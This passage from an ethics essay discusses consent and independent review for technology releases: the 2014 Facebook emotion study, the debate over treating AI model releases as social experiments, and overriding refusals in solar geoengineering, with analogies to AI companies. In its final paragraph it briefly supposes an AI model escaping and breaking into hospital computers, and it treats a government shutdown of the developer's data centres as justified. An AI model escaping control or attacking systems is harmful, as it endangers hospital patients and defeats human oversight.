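Mollen admits that the last of these is not fully settled, but he also wants the same standards because researchers can otherwise escape review by leaving the risky part to a company. In a study published in 2014, Facebook changed how many positive or negative posts some users saw, without their knowledge, to find out whether this affected what they wrote. Researchers at Cornell University then worked on the results, and Cornell's review board decided it had nothing to review because the data already existed. Mollen does not accuse them of planning this, but others could do it on purpose.

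Mollen acknowledges that the inconsistency could equally be a reason to relax the rules for universities. That may be right for low-risk work. A board that takes three months to review a harmless survey protects nobody, and if every change to a chatbot's wording needed approval, boards would have time for little else. The case for holding companies to the universities' rules is much stronger for releases that could seriously harm people outside the company. There are few enough of these for an independent board to examine, and the company's own staff have an obvious interest in approving them.

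### Does it help to call it an experiment?

Between 1972 and 1995, the United States formally assessed new technologies before they were introduced, according to *Technology Assessments and Social Experiments*, Oxford University Press's summary of a textbook chapter by the philosopher Martin Peterson. No institution has formally tried van de Poel's alternative of treating each new technology as a continuing experiment.

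Van de Poel's approach replaces the question of whether a technology is ethically acceptable with the question of whether it is an ethically acceptable social experiment. Peterson doubts that this would help, objecting that it only swaps one hard question for another. Van de Poel replied in *Why New Technologies Should be Conceived as Social Experiments* (2013), and Peterson criticised three possible reasons for adopting the idea in *What is the Point of Thinking of New Technologies as Social Experiments?* (2017).

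Peterson is right that calling the release of a model an experiment settles nothing. Anyone who thinks that developers should monitor a model, release it slowly and compensate anyone it harms can say so without mentioning experiments. The label could even make the companies look better than they should, because an experiment is supposed to produce knowledge for others, and a firm that keeps its results secret is only selling a product.

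But treating a release as an experiment has one practical advantage. Asking "Is this model acceptable?" encourages people to decide once, on the day of release. An experiment has someone in charge, a plan for what to measure and a point at which it stops, so people who think of a release this way are more likely to notice when those things are missing. The advantage would disappear if companies called their releases experiments without putting those things in place.

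### Overriding a refusal

These arguments all concern people who have not agreed, but some writers on geoengineering argue that it can be right to act even when people have refused. In *Earned Consent*, Pacaol and Tumulak (2026) respond to critics who say that no one should cool the planet by reflecting sunlight without the consent of states and their citizens. They hold that consent is not absolute, and that others may override a refusal by those who contributed most to the emissions behind the climate crisis.

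The idea has some appeal. If a man sets fire to his neighbour's house and then forbids the firefighters to cross his lawn, they should ignore him. He ordinarily has the right to keep them off, but he cannot use it to stop others from repairing the damage he did. A rich country that burned coal for two centuries is in a similar position if it forbids an island threatened by rising seas to cool the climate.

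However, nobody can cool only the countries that caused the problem. The same particles would affect people who emitted almost nothing and also refuse, and a justification for overriding an emitter's refusal does not justify overriding theirs. According to the campaign page *Who opposes solar geoengineering*, Indigenous resistance organised around the Saami Council was central to the cancellation of a Harvard experiment planned for northern Sweden. A country, unlike a single arsonist, also includes people who did not choose to cause the harm. A ten-year-old in Ohio did not choose America's power stations, and many adults voted against them.

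A milder penalty may be enough. Willners (2026) argues in *The Liability of Greenhouse Gas Emitters for Harm Due to Solar Geoengineering* that emitters who take no part in geoengineering can still be liable for the harm it causes, because they helped create the circumstances that led to it. They could owe compensation and still keep their right to object.

Another danger is that the people who want to act also decide when the crisis is bad enough to justify acting. *The Climate Emergency and Solar Geoengineering* (Corbett, 2022) defends the idea of governing by climate emergency but warns against declaring an emergency hastily. The philosopher Holly Lawford-Smith would put the question to a large, representative global sample. Her experimental findings in Australia suggest that people would refuse, and she concludes that if the rest of the world is similar, no single actor may go ahead. A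 sample cannot consent for everyone else, but the result would at least make it harder for a government to assume that humanity shares its wish to act quickly.

An AI company could similarly argue that criminals already use AI to attack hospitals, that only its next model can stop them, and that there is no time to wait for the public's approval. If its own earlier models made the attacks possible, the company would be using a danger it helped create to justify a new risk. It might still be right that the new model would help, but it should then have its evidence reviewed by someone with no financial stake in the conclusion.

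In any case, Pacaol and Tumulak's reasoning would not let the company override Grace's refusal, because she did nothing to cause the emergency. The reasoning applies much better to the company. If a developer's model escaped and began breaking into hospital computers, a government could shut down the developer's data centres over its objections, and the developer would have little basis for complaining that it wasn't asked.
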